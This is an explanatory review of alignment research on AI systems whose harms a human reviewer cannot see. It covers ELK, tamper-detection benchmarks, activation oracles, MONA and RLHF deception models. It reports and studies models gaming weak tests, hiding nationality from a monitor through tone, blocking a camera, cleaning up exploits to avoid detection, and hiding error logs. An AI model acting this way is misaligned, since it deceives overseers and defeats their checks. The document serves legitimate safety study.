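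The society in the story does get warnings. Some auditing systems always find a problem they can't demonstrate in terms people understand, while others always report that all is well. Neither kind helps, because each would give the same verdict whether or not anything was wrong. The future passes because people can't tell a true alarm from a false one.

Christiano did not present this story as a forecast. He thought it had a harder technical problem, a more competent society and a worse outcome than reality probably would, and he put it at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He expected people to have more time to find a solution, with help from AI. He also doubted that a real society would be so well organised, and thought open fraud and disorder might come much earlier, in which case people would at least see that something had gone wrong.

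### The search for an honest reporter

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that within a year they would either be well on the way to a solution or know clearly why the problem was hard. The Alignment Research Center held a public contest early in 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, the Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. A proposal won a prize if it got past every counterexample the Center had published so far. The judges then described new counterexamples.

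Several entrants suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers help another AI with some task, most often guessing the predictor's internal state. An honest description of events should help with this, but a dishonest reporter could convey the same information through its choice of words, or through its answers to questions people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

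Another idea was to penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the world changes only slightly. If a thief puts up a false picture of the room faster and faster, a human simulator will answer "stolen" until the movement fits between two camera frames, then switch to "safe". But a small change in the predictor's calculations can represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding "not" to one of them may change where it places the diamond.

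The Alignment Research Center's next approach, proposed in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, was to find the normal reason why the predictor expects to see a diamond, then check whether the same reason applies to a new plan. This does not require the reporter to describe the world. Normally, the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next because its atoms stay in a stable arrangement and reflect light in the same way. If a thief swaps in a replica between frames, the picture stays the same because the thief copied the diamond carefully. The normal reason no longer applies, even if the replica matches the diamond atom for atom.

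This would catch a deception without anyone having to understand it. It could also raise a false alarm when the diamond is safe for some new reason, so people would need a way to handle false alarms. A more basic problem is that nobody has a satisfactory definition of an "explanation" for what a large network does. The Center thinks there is a good chance that finding the explanations will be impossible even with a definition.

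In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simpler detectors on "quirky" models, which give wrong answers in certain circumstances. Some detectors separated normal from abnormal behaviour well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The researchers concluded that the technique might suit low-stakes uses but was not ready for high-stakes ones.

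Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had by then built a computer test based on the vault. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) generated short programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a list that contains a diamond. Three measurements check the list's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In one example, the robber takes the diamond but the list still passes all three measurements, because the robber leaves an equally hard rock and other lines of code fake the shine reading and the description.

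Roger and colleagues trained the detectors on 5,000 simple programs whose measurements were known to be truthful and 20,000 others without the true answers. A tenth of the second group were fakes that satisfied all three measurements. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random genuine success above a random fake, so guessing would score 0.5. They also built three other datasets. For one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI with a profit target. In some of them, the AI planned to forge a bank's website instead of earning the money.

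On the diamond programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines, though the paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about how close the techniques came to a detector trained on the true answers. On the stories, the best technique learned from cases where the measurements contradicted one another, a sign that tampering had only partly succeeded, but it was still far from perfect. On a dataset of faulty programs that passed their tests, none of the new techniques did significantly better than the baselines.

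The models were small even for 2023, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and people had designed most of the tampering by hand. The results therefore show that a model's internal calculations can sometimes reveal a fake, but not how well this would work against an AI searching for fakes the detector would miss.

### Reading a model's activations

More recent work tries to translate a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text, into ordinary language. Activations probably contain information worth translating. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes how earlier researchers used simple linear detectors to recover correct answers from the activations of models whose written answers were wrong.

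An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training oracles for four models on about a million examples, which took 10 hours on a single high-end chip for the smallest model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that the oracles could recover information that researchers had trained into a model but that did not appear in the text it was reading. It also reports that further training on the activations of a model with a secret could leave an oracle unable to detect the secret concept.

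An oracle also gives no sign of how certain it is. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. An answer such as "the model is thinking about security" would do little to help a reviewer determine whether the diamond is still there.

*Natural language autoencoders* describe a model's activations without needing a specific question. One model turns an activation into a short description in English, and another tries to rebuild the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for how closely the rebuilt numbers match the original. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors commonly use these tools before a model's release. During the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, they found cases in which the model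 appeared to be reasoning about a grader, although the prompt had not mentioned grading and the model's output did not acknowledge it. In another case, the descriptions characterised a model's clean-up after an exploit as an attempt to avoid detection, a sign that an auditor who read only the model's output would have missed.

The method resembles the proposal from the ELK contest to reward a reporter whose answers help another AI guess the predictor's state, and it has a similar weakness. A description can help rebuild the numbers and still contain false statements. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that the method's inventors warned that nothing in the training goal forces a description to be faithful, and that users still mostly judge descriptions by how well the numbers can be rebuilt from them.

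The way training starts is another reason for caution. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), developers first teach the describing model to match activations with Claude-written summaries of the preceding text. A tool might therefore work out what text the model was reading and comment on that. Researchers call this *text inversion*, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) names it as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. Such a tool would be much like a human simulator, because its answers would depend on evidence a person could already see.

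One experiment rules this out in a simple case. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models that researchers had trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. The secret word appeared in the tool's descriptions at 14% to 27% of the positions in the text. Models with different secrets received identical text, so the differences between their descriptions must have come from the activations. This is evidence that the tool was translating the activations, although the secret was a single familiar word and the experimenters knew the answer. An auditor who didn't know it would have to decide which of the many words in the descriptions mattered.

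Other methods try to change how the model answers. *MechELK* (2026) adds a "knowledge direction" to a model's activations to bring out what it knows, and sets the strength of that addition by testing it on questions with known answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model to adjust its behaviour to the quality of oversight it is told to expect, so that people can later ask for the behaviour that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. Both methods depend on generalizing from cases people can check to cases they can't. A model might learn to tell the ideal evaluator the truth, or it might learn to say what an exceptionally careful human would believe, and these answers would differ for a theft that no human could spot.

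### Approving steps instead of outcomes

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives two arguments for this approach. The practical argument is that outcomes often arrive too late to learn from. A developer can quickly collect data on what keeps people watching videos, but not on the effects of a policy thirty years from now. Under the alternative, a system asked whether a patient should take iron supplements might find relevant studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, throw out the weak ones, and combine the rest. A reviewer could inspect each stage without waiting to see whether the patient got better.

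Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this approach at Google DeepMind in 2025. They compared MONA, which rewards each step without waiting to see where it leads, with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods received the same feedback, so the only difference was whether later rewards could influence the training of earlier steps.

In the first setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. It received one score for valid and correct tests and another for code that passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, so that poor code would pass. Its measured score rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better code. The experimenters ran each method ten times. They had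 told the model to begin as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, so the result does not show how often an ordinary model would learn to cheat this way.

The second setting involved hidden messages. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet its penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

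The ordinary model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the experimenters changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary instead mentioned "very little disposable income". Across the applications, changing the nationality made the ordinary model's decisions much less accurate but had no effect on the accuracy of the MONA model's. The penalty for mentioning nationality did not seem to have taught the model to hide its reasoning. In one run, the team accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the model still encoded nationality in tone, probably because it already tended not to mention it.

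The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera, much like the SmartVault. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each step. The game ended when the camera detected a box going in, so an agent that left the camera unblocked could score only once. An agent that blocked the camera with a box could score twice, which gave it a higher total if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

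These results hold only if the overseer's approval doesn't depend on outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the final decision. The tone of the summaries again began to encode nationality, and the fixed copy responded to it. Consulting better forecasters could cause the same problem. Traders in a prediction market might notice the code, correctly predict a high score, and lead the overseer to approve a summary without knowing why it was good.

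MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could look up the expected answers and write code that returned them. A developer therefore has to keep each step small enough for a person to judge, which might mean very small steps for a very capable AI. Even then, a plan whose steps each look sensible can end badly if the overseer misjudges where they lead.

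The drawback is that steps people can follow may work less well than steps they can't. Letting the agent in the grid plan further ahead tended to improve its performance, but also made it more likely to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for 2025 systems, and recommend it mainly when developers trust neither their measures of success nor their ability to catch cheating.

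This drawback is larger for some tasks than for others. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that a model trained to judge each step of a solution was much more reliable than one trained on final results, but OpenAI said nobody knew how far this would extend beyond mathematics. People can check the steps of a mathematical solution, so feedback on them helps a model find good answers. The experiment does not show what happens when no person would approve the best available step.

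Ought accepts that developers can almost always improve a single score by training a whole system on it, and that the system's separate parts then soon lose their meaning. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way performed much better than more structured ones and replaced them. Ought hopes that people will switch to process-based systems for the most important decisions once the danger is clear, if those systems are good enough by then. In Christiano's story, people see the danger while they can still turn the machines off, but no country is willing to fall behind by doing so first.

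## Philosophical arguments about harms a reviewer would not recognise

Suppose researchers succeed in building a direct translator, which reports everything the AI knows to the reviewer. This would be enough in the SmartVault, because an owner who hears that the diamond is gone knows that something is wrong. But a reviewer might read a true description of a terrible future and still approve it because of a mistaken moral view, because nobody can tell from the facts whether anyone is suffering, or because events have changed what the reviewer cares about.

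### Moral error

Yudkowsky asks how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to seeing America in 2000. Abolitionists might have been glad that slavery had ended. Others would have been horrified that the federal government had forced this on every state. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. He concludes that the future, however good, will contain something that horrifies people today.

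The reviewers in this example object to a future that is better than their own time, but the same standards would also lead them to approve bad futures. Many white voters of 1800 would have approved of a rich and peaceful America in 2000 that still had slavery, even if the first sentence of the summary mentioned it, because slavery seemed normal to them. Yudkowsky lists present practices that later generations might consider crimes, such as keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. If he is right about any of them, a future that continued the practice on an enormous scale could pass review today even if the summary described it openly.

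The historical record makes it very likely that people today hold some mistaken moral views, but it is weaker evidence that those mistakes would lead them to approve a catastrophe. The outcome of a review also depends on who the reviewers are. People enslaved in 1800 could already see that slavery was wrong, and a panel that gave them a veto would have rejected a future that included it. Giving victims a veto doesn't work when they can't take part, as with chimpanzees or people not yet born.

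People can go wrong by their own standards, even if a sceptic is right that the reviewers of 1800 made no mistake and values simply changed. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred the box he asked for would not give him the diamond he wanted. Later, Fred decides to kill Steve and says this is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, and he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. If he hated Steve less, his earlier decision would horrify him.

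Yudkowsky uses *distance* to mean how hard it would be to explain to people what they would want if they knew more and thought for longer. At a short distance, they agree as soon as someone explains. At a medium distance, they need extended education and argument, and at a long distance they find the conclusion incomprehensible. A summary can correct a short-distance mistake, such as a wrong belief about where a diamond is, in one sentence. But a reviewer with a medium-distance mistake would need more education than a summary can contain, so they would have to trust a warning without understanding the reasons for it.

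He would give such warnings more weight than recommendations. If people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can follow, that would be a good reason not to destroy existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake.

One way to catch harms a reviewer would not recognise is to give the veto to an idealised version of the reviewer, who knows more and reasons better. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Thomas Cederborg argues that this might not protect even the person whose mind the designers started from. There are many ways to make a human mind wiser, and Cederborg thinks none of them is objectively correct, so even a very clever AI could not find the right one.

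In his main example, designers try to idealise a man called Steve, but they have misunderstood what a human mind is. They produce a brilliant mind that knows about this mistake, and so knows that it did not really come from a human. This makes it so uncomfortable about overruling humans that it approves a plan that will hurt Steve. Steve doesn't object, because he doesn't understand the mistake, and the AI doesn't object, because the procedures the designers chose define its goal.

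The designers might add a rule that the idealised mind must approve of the procedure that produced it. Cederborg replies that this favours minds like "Dave", who approves of a procedure only if it produces Dave. The rule also tends to exclude minds that have found a fault in the procedure, and the AI's goal may depend on the same fault. Even if the idealised Steve protects Steve, he may approve a plan that is terrible for Bill, who has no veto.

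These examples show that an idealised veto can fail, but not how often it would. Cederborg accepts that the veto might protect people, and compares it to a seat belt, which becomes dangerous if the driver believes it makes crashes harmless. Designers could idealise Steve in several ways, under different assumptions, and let any one of the resulting versions stop the plan. A strange scruple in one version would then matter less, but a mistake that all the designers shared would affect every version.

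### Harms with no outward sign

Even a reviewer with excellent values needs to know whether a future contains anyone who can be helped or harmed. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines that people learn to copy human minds onto computers. Instead of using their own mental skills, the copies begin to rent modules to do their accounts, put their thoughts into words and eventually, with an "executive" module, run their lives. More efficient competitors gradually displace the copies that still do everything themselves. In the end there may be only specialised modules and no conscious minds.

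Bostrom imagines a society that could be richer and more advanced than any today, but would have no conscious beings to benefit from it. He calls this "an uninhabited society" and, in later work, "a Disneyland with no children". He thinks machines could be conscious, so he objects to the absence of consciousness, not to machines replacing biological humans.

Competition could produce this outcome even if nobody was trying to impress a reviewer, though Bostrom sees no strong reason to assume either that it would favour empty societies or that it wouldn't. Consciousness might survive if humour, art and play remained useful for showing off one's abilities, as a peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy. But many animal displays evolved to attract mates, and attracting mates would not matter to minds that reproduce by copying themselves. Those minds could also hire an auditor to certify their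 abilities instead of displaying them.

A reviewer could also overlook minds that are present and suffering. An AI trying to predict human behaviour might simulate people in such detail that the simulations were conscious, put them through distressing situations and then delete them. Bostrom calls this *mind crime*. Everyone outside the computer could be safe and happy, so an accurate summary of the outside world could describe an excellent future.

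The amount of suffering could be very large. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that experienced time is proportional to the speed of the computation, and that two runs of a program produce twice as much experience as one. If so, a million simulated people running at a thousand times human speed would live through about 114,000 years of experience in an hour.

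The readers who discussed *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, disagreed about how serious mind crime is. One pointed out that it doesn't stop actual humans from getting on with their lives. Another would count the future as a qualified success if the AI stopped once it was wise enough to see the harm, but thought an AI that never stopped might do more harm than good. An outside observer might not be able to tell such an AI from one that had never committed mind crime.

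A reviewer could ask the simulated people how they feel, or watch how they behave. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch describes an obstacle to this, which he calls the "gaming problem". An injured animal guarding its wound is some evidence of pain, because the animal has not learned this behaviour from descriptions of pain. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing about feelings, so it can produce signs of feeling whether or not it feels anything. Developers can also train a model to deny having feelings, so a denial is not much better as evidence.

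More evidence of this type would not help. If *C* is the claim that a system is conscious and *E* is something it writes, Bayes' rule says that the odds of *C* after reading *E* are:

P(*C*) / P(not *C*) × P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)

If the system is equally likely to write a moving diary whether or not it is conscious, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the diary doesn't change the odds that the system is conscious. A reviewer who starts out 50% confident that it is conscious will still be 50% confident after reading a million pages.

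The reviewer needs to know which features make a system conscious. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *AI and Consciousness*, lists ten that might be essential. One is unity, which means that a mind's simultaneous experiences belong together in a larger experience. If researchers knew that unity was essential and how to detect it, a reviewer could learn from a summary as short as "none of these systems has unity" that nobody was suffering inside them.

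However, nobody knows which of the ten features are essential. Schwitzgebel expects people to build thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is in dispute before anyone knows which are. He cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 60% expected it by 2100.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest using digital minds as inspectors, which could examine everything on a private computer, report whether a crime was taking place, and then erase their memory of the rest. This could reveal a secret simulation, but the inspector would still have to know whether the simulated people could suffer.

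Honest reporters have the same limitation, because they can only report what a model believes. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether models believe their own denials of sentience, which compared their answers with the outputs of classifiers trained on their internal activations. In one test, Qwen3-32b answered 51 questions about sentience. When the questions were about itself, the model gave "yes" an average probability of 12%, and the classifier gave it 7%. When they were about humans, the figures were 97% and 98%. The classifier found no sign that the model secretly considered itself sentient. But a model could be sincerely wrong about itself, and a direct translator would pass on the mistake.

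An author who doesn't know whether anyone is suffering can state that uncertainty in a summary. "This future contains ten billion minds that may be in agony" is short and easy to understand, and a cautious reviewer who read it would reject that future. *The Interests of Digital Minds* defends this kind of caution with a story about two pest exterminators who have sealed up a building. One hears what might be knocking from inside, and the other mistakenly argues that they should start fumigating because they aren't certain anyone is there.

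Caution can also go too far. Schwitzgebel warns that people might sacrifice real human interests for machines that feel nothing. A reviewer who rejected every future containing AI systems whose consciousness is uncertain might have to reject nearly every future with advanced AI.

### Reviewers whose judgement has changed

In Armstrong's siren world scenario, the inspector comes to approve of the world while inspecting it. Real reviewers may live with the systems they are supposed to judge for years, and the systems could change the reviewers' beliefs during that time.

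In a discussion of Christiano's 2021 story, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked why its characters don't go collectively insane as nations, political factions and individuals aim AI-powered propaganda at one another. Christiano replied that people's own AI systems would look at most messages first and explain what effect the sender intended. Dai then imagined an attacker who tells an AI to talk to Christiano, for years if necessary, until he believes some ideology X and spreads it to his friends. Each message would look like part of an ordinary conversation about ethics.

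Christiano thought that recognising a manipulative message would take about as much skill as writing one. Suppose the attacker's AI drafts several replies that a sincere person might send, and always sends the one that most promotes some outcome X. An equally capable AI on Christiano's side can measure how strongly each message promotes X, and will detect if they all push the same way. If a sincere person's messages were equally likely to push in either direction, the chance of twenty in a row favouring X would be about one in a million.

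Christiano acknowledged a gap in this defence. His AI never sees the drafts that the attacker throws away. If there are good reasons to believe X, a sincere person's messages will also mostly favour X, so one-sided messages do not show whether the sender is manipulating him. Christiano thought this could happen only when the right answer depended on something that other people knew but he and his AI did not. Dai was more worried about false philosophical claims. Christiano and his AI might both be unable to find the error in such a claim, because nobody has worked out which kinds of philosophical reasoning reliably lead to the truth.

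A strict filter could also do harm. If everyone's AI treats an unexpected change of mind as a sign of an attack, people may stop saying things that nobody's AI would have predicted. Dai feared that moral progress would then depend on "what AI filters expect and let pass". A filter based on the opinions of 1800 might have treated a slaveholder's turn against slavery as a sign of manipulation.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any attacker. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because these systems need people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments will have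 less reason to look after people. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens.

The usual indicators could look healthy throughout. GDP could grow quickly while a growing share of the economy went into computing centres and calculations that served no human purpose. Crime and petty corruption could fall, and public services could improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what the existing laws were. Kulveit and colleagues see a parallel in the Indigenous cultures of North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence within modern states.

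Part of the problem is that these indicators leave out human influence, and better measurements would help with that. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. But these figures are useful only to reviewers who care about them. They also fear that AI-driven media could reliably override people's judgement and values. A reviewer who grew up with such media might be pleased to read that AI makes 95% of important decisions.

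Some writers warn that there may be harms people cannot "even recognize in advance". The loss of human influence is not yet one of them, since these writers can describe it and explain why it is bad. Reviewers could still approve a future with that loss, either because they live later and no longer mind it or because they live now and don't believe the warning.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes only feedbacks that make things worse. Societies also notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise against it, so he expects conflicts and reversals instead of a steady slide. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to displace those who resist, and companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička's objection seems strongest for the early years, when strikes and elections are still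 effective. It becomes weaker if machines replace the workers who would have gone on strike and the soldiers who would have refused to fire on them. In the most extreme version, people can no longer afford necessities, which any reviewer would recognise as a catastrophe, but perhaps too late to act.

### Asking less of the reviewer

People can reject some of the worst futures without a complete moral theory. Yudkowsky's Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is. He still would not want anyone to build an AI that filled the solar system with paperclips. Mass death is just as easy to recognise, and people in 1800 and 2000 would agree that it is bad. A reviewer who checked only whether people were alive and healthy would therefore stop many catastrophes, but could approve a prosperous slave society and would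 miss the suffering of simulated people. The reviewer might also miss a slow change into Bostrom's empty society, if minds gave up one skill at a time and nobody seemed to die.

Reviewers can also refuse to approve anything permanent. Yudkowsky argues that the first version of a very powerful AI should not start with irreversible choices already made. He would have it follow the combined wishes of humankind, because humankind could later decide to let the AI grant each person's wishes separately. If it started with separate wishes, nobody would have the power to change the arrangement for everyone. When people can undo a decision, today's reviewer mainly needs to judge whether later generations will be able to notice and correct a mistake. Being able to reverse a decision doesn't help anyone who suffers in the meantime, and it fails as a safeguard if later generations lose that ability or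 no longer want to use it.

Christiano wants people to stay in control for a similar reason. He hopes society can mature in a way that looks good to its members, while they keep enough control to do whatever they later decide is right. He would put off the hardest moral questions until after the period of rapid technological change. He expects most people to prefer this to building an AI that reaches the right conclusions about everything.

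Dai replied that people could have both, because an AI with good judgement could advise them and let them decide. He also feared that people in a confusing, fast-changing world might lock in their present values for protection, because they could not tell moral progress from corruption. Christiano agreed that even a protected society might fail to develop as it wished, and might have to decide which changes to resist. He thought this problem was largely separate from getting AI systems to do what people intend.

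Keeping people in control still requires a moral judgement about who counts as a person. Most people with political power in the United States in 1800 would have excluded enslaved people, and reviewers today could make the same mistake about a conscious machine.

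## Mathematical models of what summaries lose and what optimisation does with the loss

A reviewer with faultless values still sees only a summary of a future. Mathematical models help show when the missing information matters, and what happens if a planner searches for the future that scores best on the summary.

### Counting worlds

If a full description of a world takes *N* bits and a summary takes *n* bits, an average of 2ᴺ⁻ⁿ worlds share each summary. For example, if worlds differ only in 40 yes-or-no features and a report lists ten of them, there are 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible worlds but only 1,024 possible reports, so each report fits 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) worlds.

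Suppose one of the unreported features is whether a society keeps slaves, and every world with slavery is terrible. Then half the worlds that produce each report are terrible, even if all ten reported features look perfect. A reviewer who approves even one report will pass some terrible worlds, so the weak reading is true for this summary rule.

However, the argument depends little on how many worlds fit each report. If slavery is one of the ten reported features and nothing else can make a world terrible, each report still fits over a billion worlds, but the reviewer can reject every terrible one. Statisticians call a summary *sufficient* if the full data would add nothing on the question at hand. For example, people need only the number of heads to estimate a coin's bias from 40 tosses. About 138 billion sequences contain exactly 20 heads, and all of them give the same estimate.

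Similarly, if reviewers can work out a world's value from its summary, they can reject every terrible world, however much else the summary leaves out. A problem arises only when a terrible world and an acceptable one have the same summary, because reviewers then have to accept both or reject both.

The result also depends on when the reviewer chooses the questions. If the reviewer picks ten of the 40 features at random after the planner has settled on a world, the reviewer has a 25% chance of catching a world with one terrible feature and a 78% chance of catching a world with five. Either world passes many of the possible questionnaires but never all of them, so this model does not support the strong reading.

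### Attributes that nobody mentioned

A planner that picked worlds at random would choose a terrible one only by chance. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a planner that optimises. In its model, people value several attributes of the world and want more of each, but resources are limited, so the attributes can't all increase together. A human gives the planner, a robot, a score that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise that score.

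One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue (*A*), the quality of engagement (*B*), the diversity of content (*C*) and the well-being of the community (*D*), and the site's total value is *A* + *B* + *C* + *D*. Users have limited attention and the page has limited space, so *A*² + *B*² + *C*² + *D*² can be at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, and the designers score only *A* and *B*.

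Suppose the site starts with *A* and *B* at 1 and *C* and *D* at 7, which uses up all the resources. No attribute can fall below zero. The table shows what happens as the robot raises its score.

| *A* and *B* (each) | *C* and *D* (each) | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

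The trade-off gets steadily worse. A small increase in *A* reduces *C* by *A*/*C* times that amount. At the start, the robot gives up one unit of diversity for every seven units of revenue, which is a good trade. By the time *A* is 7 and *C* is 1, it gives up seven units of diversity for each unit of revenue. Diversity isn't part of the score, so the robot accepts any loss of it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the world settles under this kind of optimisation, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum. They point out that this need not be bad. On the website, total value ends only a little below where it started, because no attribute can fall below zero.

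Their main theorem covers worse cases. It assumes that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible worlds worth at least *u* is compact for every *u*.) It also assumes that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, the robot will eventually push total value below any given level, whichever attributes the score mentions.

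A smaller example meets both conditions. Let total value be revenue *A* plus well-being *W*, where both start at zero and resources limit them to *e*ᴬ + *e*ᵂ ≤ 2. If the robot lowers well-being to −10, revenue can rise to about 0.693. Lowering well-being to −100 adds only 0.00002 more, but a robot that maximises revenue will make that trade even though no person would.

The model assumes that the robot can always gain something by running down an attribute nobody mentioned, but many goods depend on one another. A robot that wanted productive workers would have to keep them reasonably healthy even if health was not part of its score, at least until it could replace them with machines. The theorem is therefore most worrying for optimisers powerful enough to secure one good without the others it usually depends on.

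Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The robot could hold every unmentioned attribute constant, though this is hard when people can't list the attributes. Or the human could update the score at regular intervals. In the worst case, the robot might destroy something precious for a tiny gain before the next update, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. But if the robot never wastes resources and changes the world slowly enough, the human can keep making things better by scoring whichever attributes currently add the most value per unit of resource. On the website, these are *A* and *B* until all four attributes reach 5, and then the human should stop the robot.

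Combining the remedies leads to the best possible world if value and resource costs follow suitably smooth curves. But updating the score well requires the human to see the whole state of the world at each step. A reviewer whose dashboard showed only *A* and *B* would see both numbers keep rising and have no reason to stop at 5.

### Feedback from a partial view

Many developers train AI models through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare examples of a model's behaviour and training favours the behaviour they prefer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what models learn from RLHF when people see only part of what the model did.

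In their model, a sequence of events *s* has a real value *G*(*s*), but the reviewer sees only an observation *o*, such as a log file. The reviewer then assigns a probability *B*(*s′* | *o*) to each sequence *s′* that might lie behind it. The reviewer's estimate is the average value over those possibilities:

Ĝ(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s′* | *o*) × *G*(*s′*)

If the same events can produce several different observations, the formula also averages over those. When the reviewer compares two examples, they are more likely to choose the one with the higher estimate, Ĝ. Lang and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons, RLHF favours the behaviour with the highest average Ĝ over the behaviour with the highest average *G*.

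Their main example is an AI that installs software and can hide error messages. For illustration, say that a working installation is worth 6, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −5 and no attempt 0, and that half of all attempts fail. When the log is empty, the reviewer believes with probability *p* that the AI hid a failure and with probability 1 − *p* that it didn't try.

Honest logging has an average value of ½ × 6 + ½ × (−2) = 2, and the reviewer estimates it correctly. Hiding errors has an average value of ½ × 6 + ½ × (−5) = 0.5, but the reviewer's estimate is ½ × 6 + ½ × (−5*p*) = 3 − 2.5*p*. If *p* is 0.1, the reviewer values hiding errors at 2.75, so training teaches the AI to hide them. If *p* is above 0.4, the reviewer rates honest logging higher.

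Lang and colleagues call this failure *deceptive inflation*. It occurs when an AI's behaviour looks better than some reference behaviour and also makes the reviewer overestimate it by more, on average. The opposite failure is *overjustification*, in which the AI reduces the reviewer's underestimates but does worse work. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to plan next week's. A reviewer who is too suspicious of short logs may get long, tedious ones showing that everything went well.

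They proved that if training produces behaviour that looks better than the best behaviour but is worse, at least one of these failures must be present. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. Apparent value minus real value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. This difference must be larger for the trained behaviour than for the best behaviour, so its average overestimate must be larger, its average underestimate must be smaller, or both.

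A reviewer who knew exactly how the AI behaved, and reasoned perfectly about the consequences, would not be fooled on average. In the example, a reviewer who knew that the AI always hides its errors would treat every empty log as a failure. Setting *p* to 1 gives the correct estimate of 0.5. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic, but it shows that knowing how a plan was selected can make up for not seeing the plan in full.

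Another approach is to leave the reviewer's beliefs alone and train the AI to allow for them. If the designers know that an empty log led the reviewer to assume nothing happened, they can attach the reviewer's rating to "nothing happened" instead of to the hidden failure. But some uncertainty about the reviewer's values can remain even with unlimited feedback and a perfect model of the reviewer. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI switched off error messages, and the reviewer considers both cases equally likely. An average rating of 6 could mean that the reviewer values both cases at 6, or that they value switching the messages off at 100 and leaving them on at −88. An AI that settled on the second pair of values would learn to switch the messages off.

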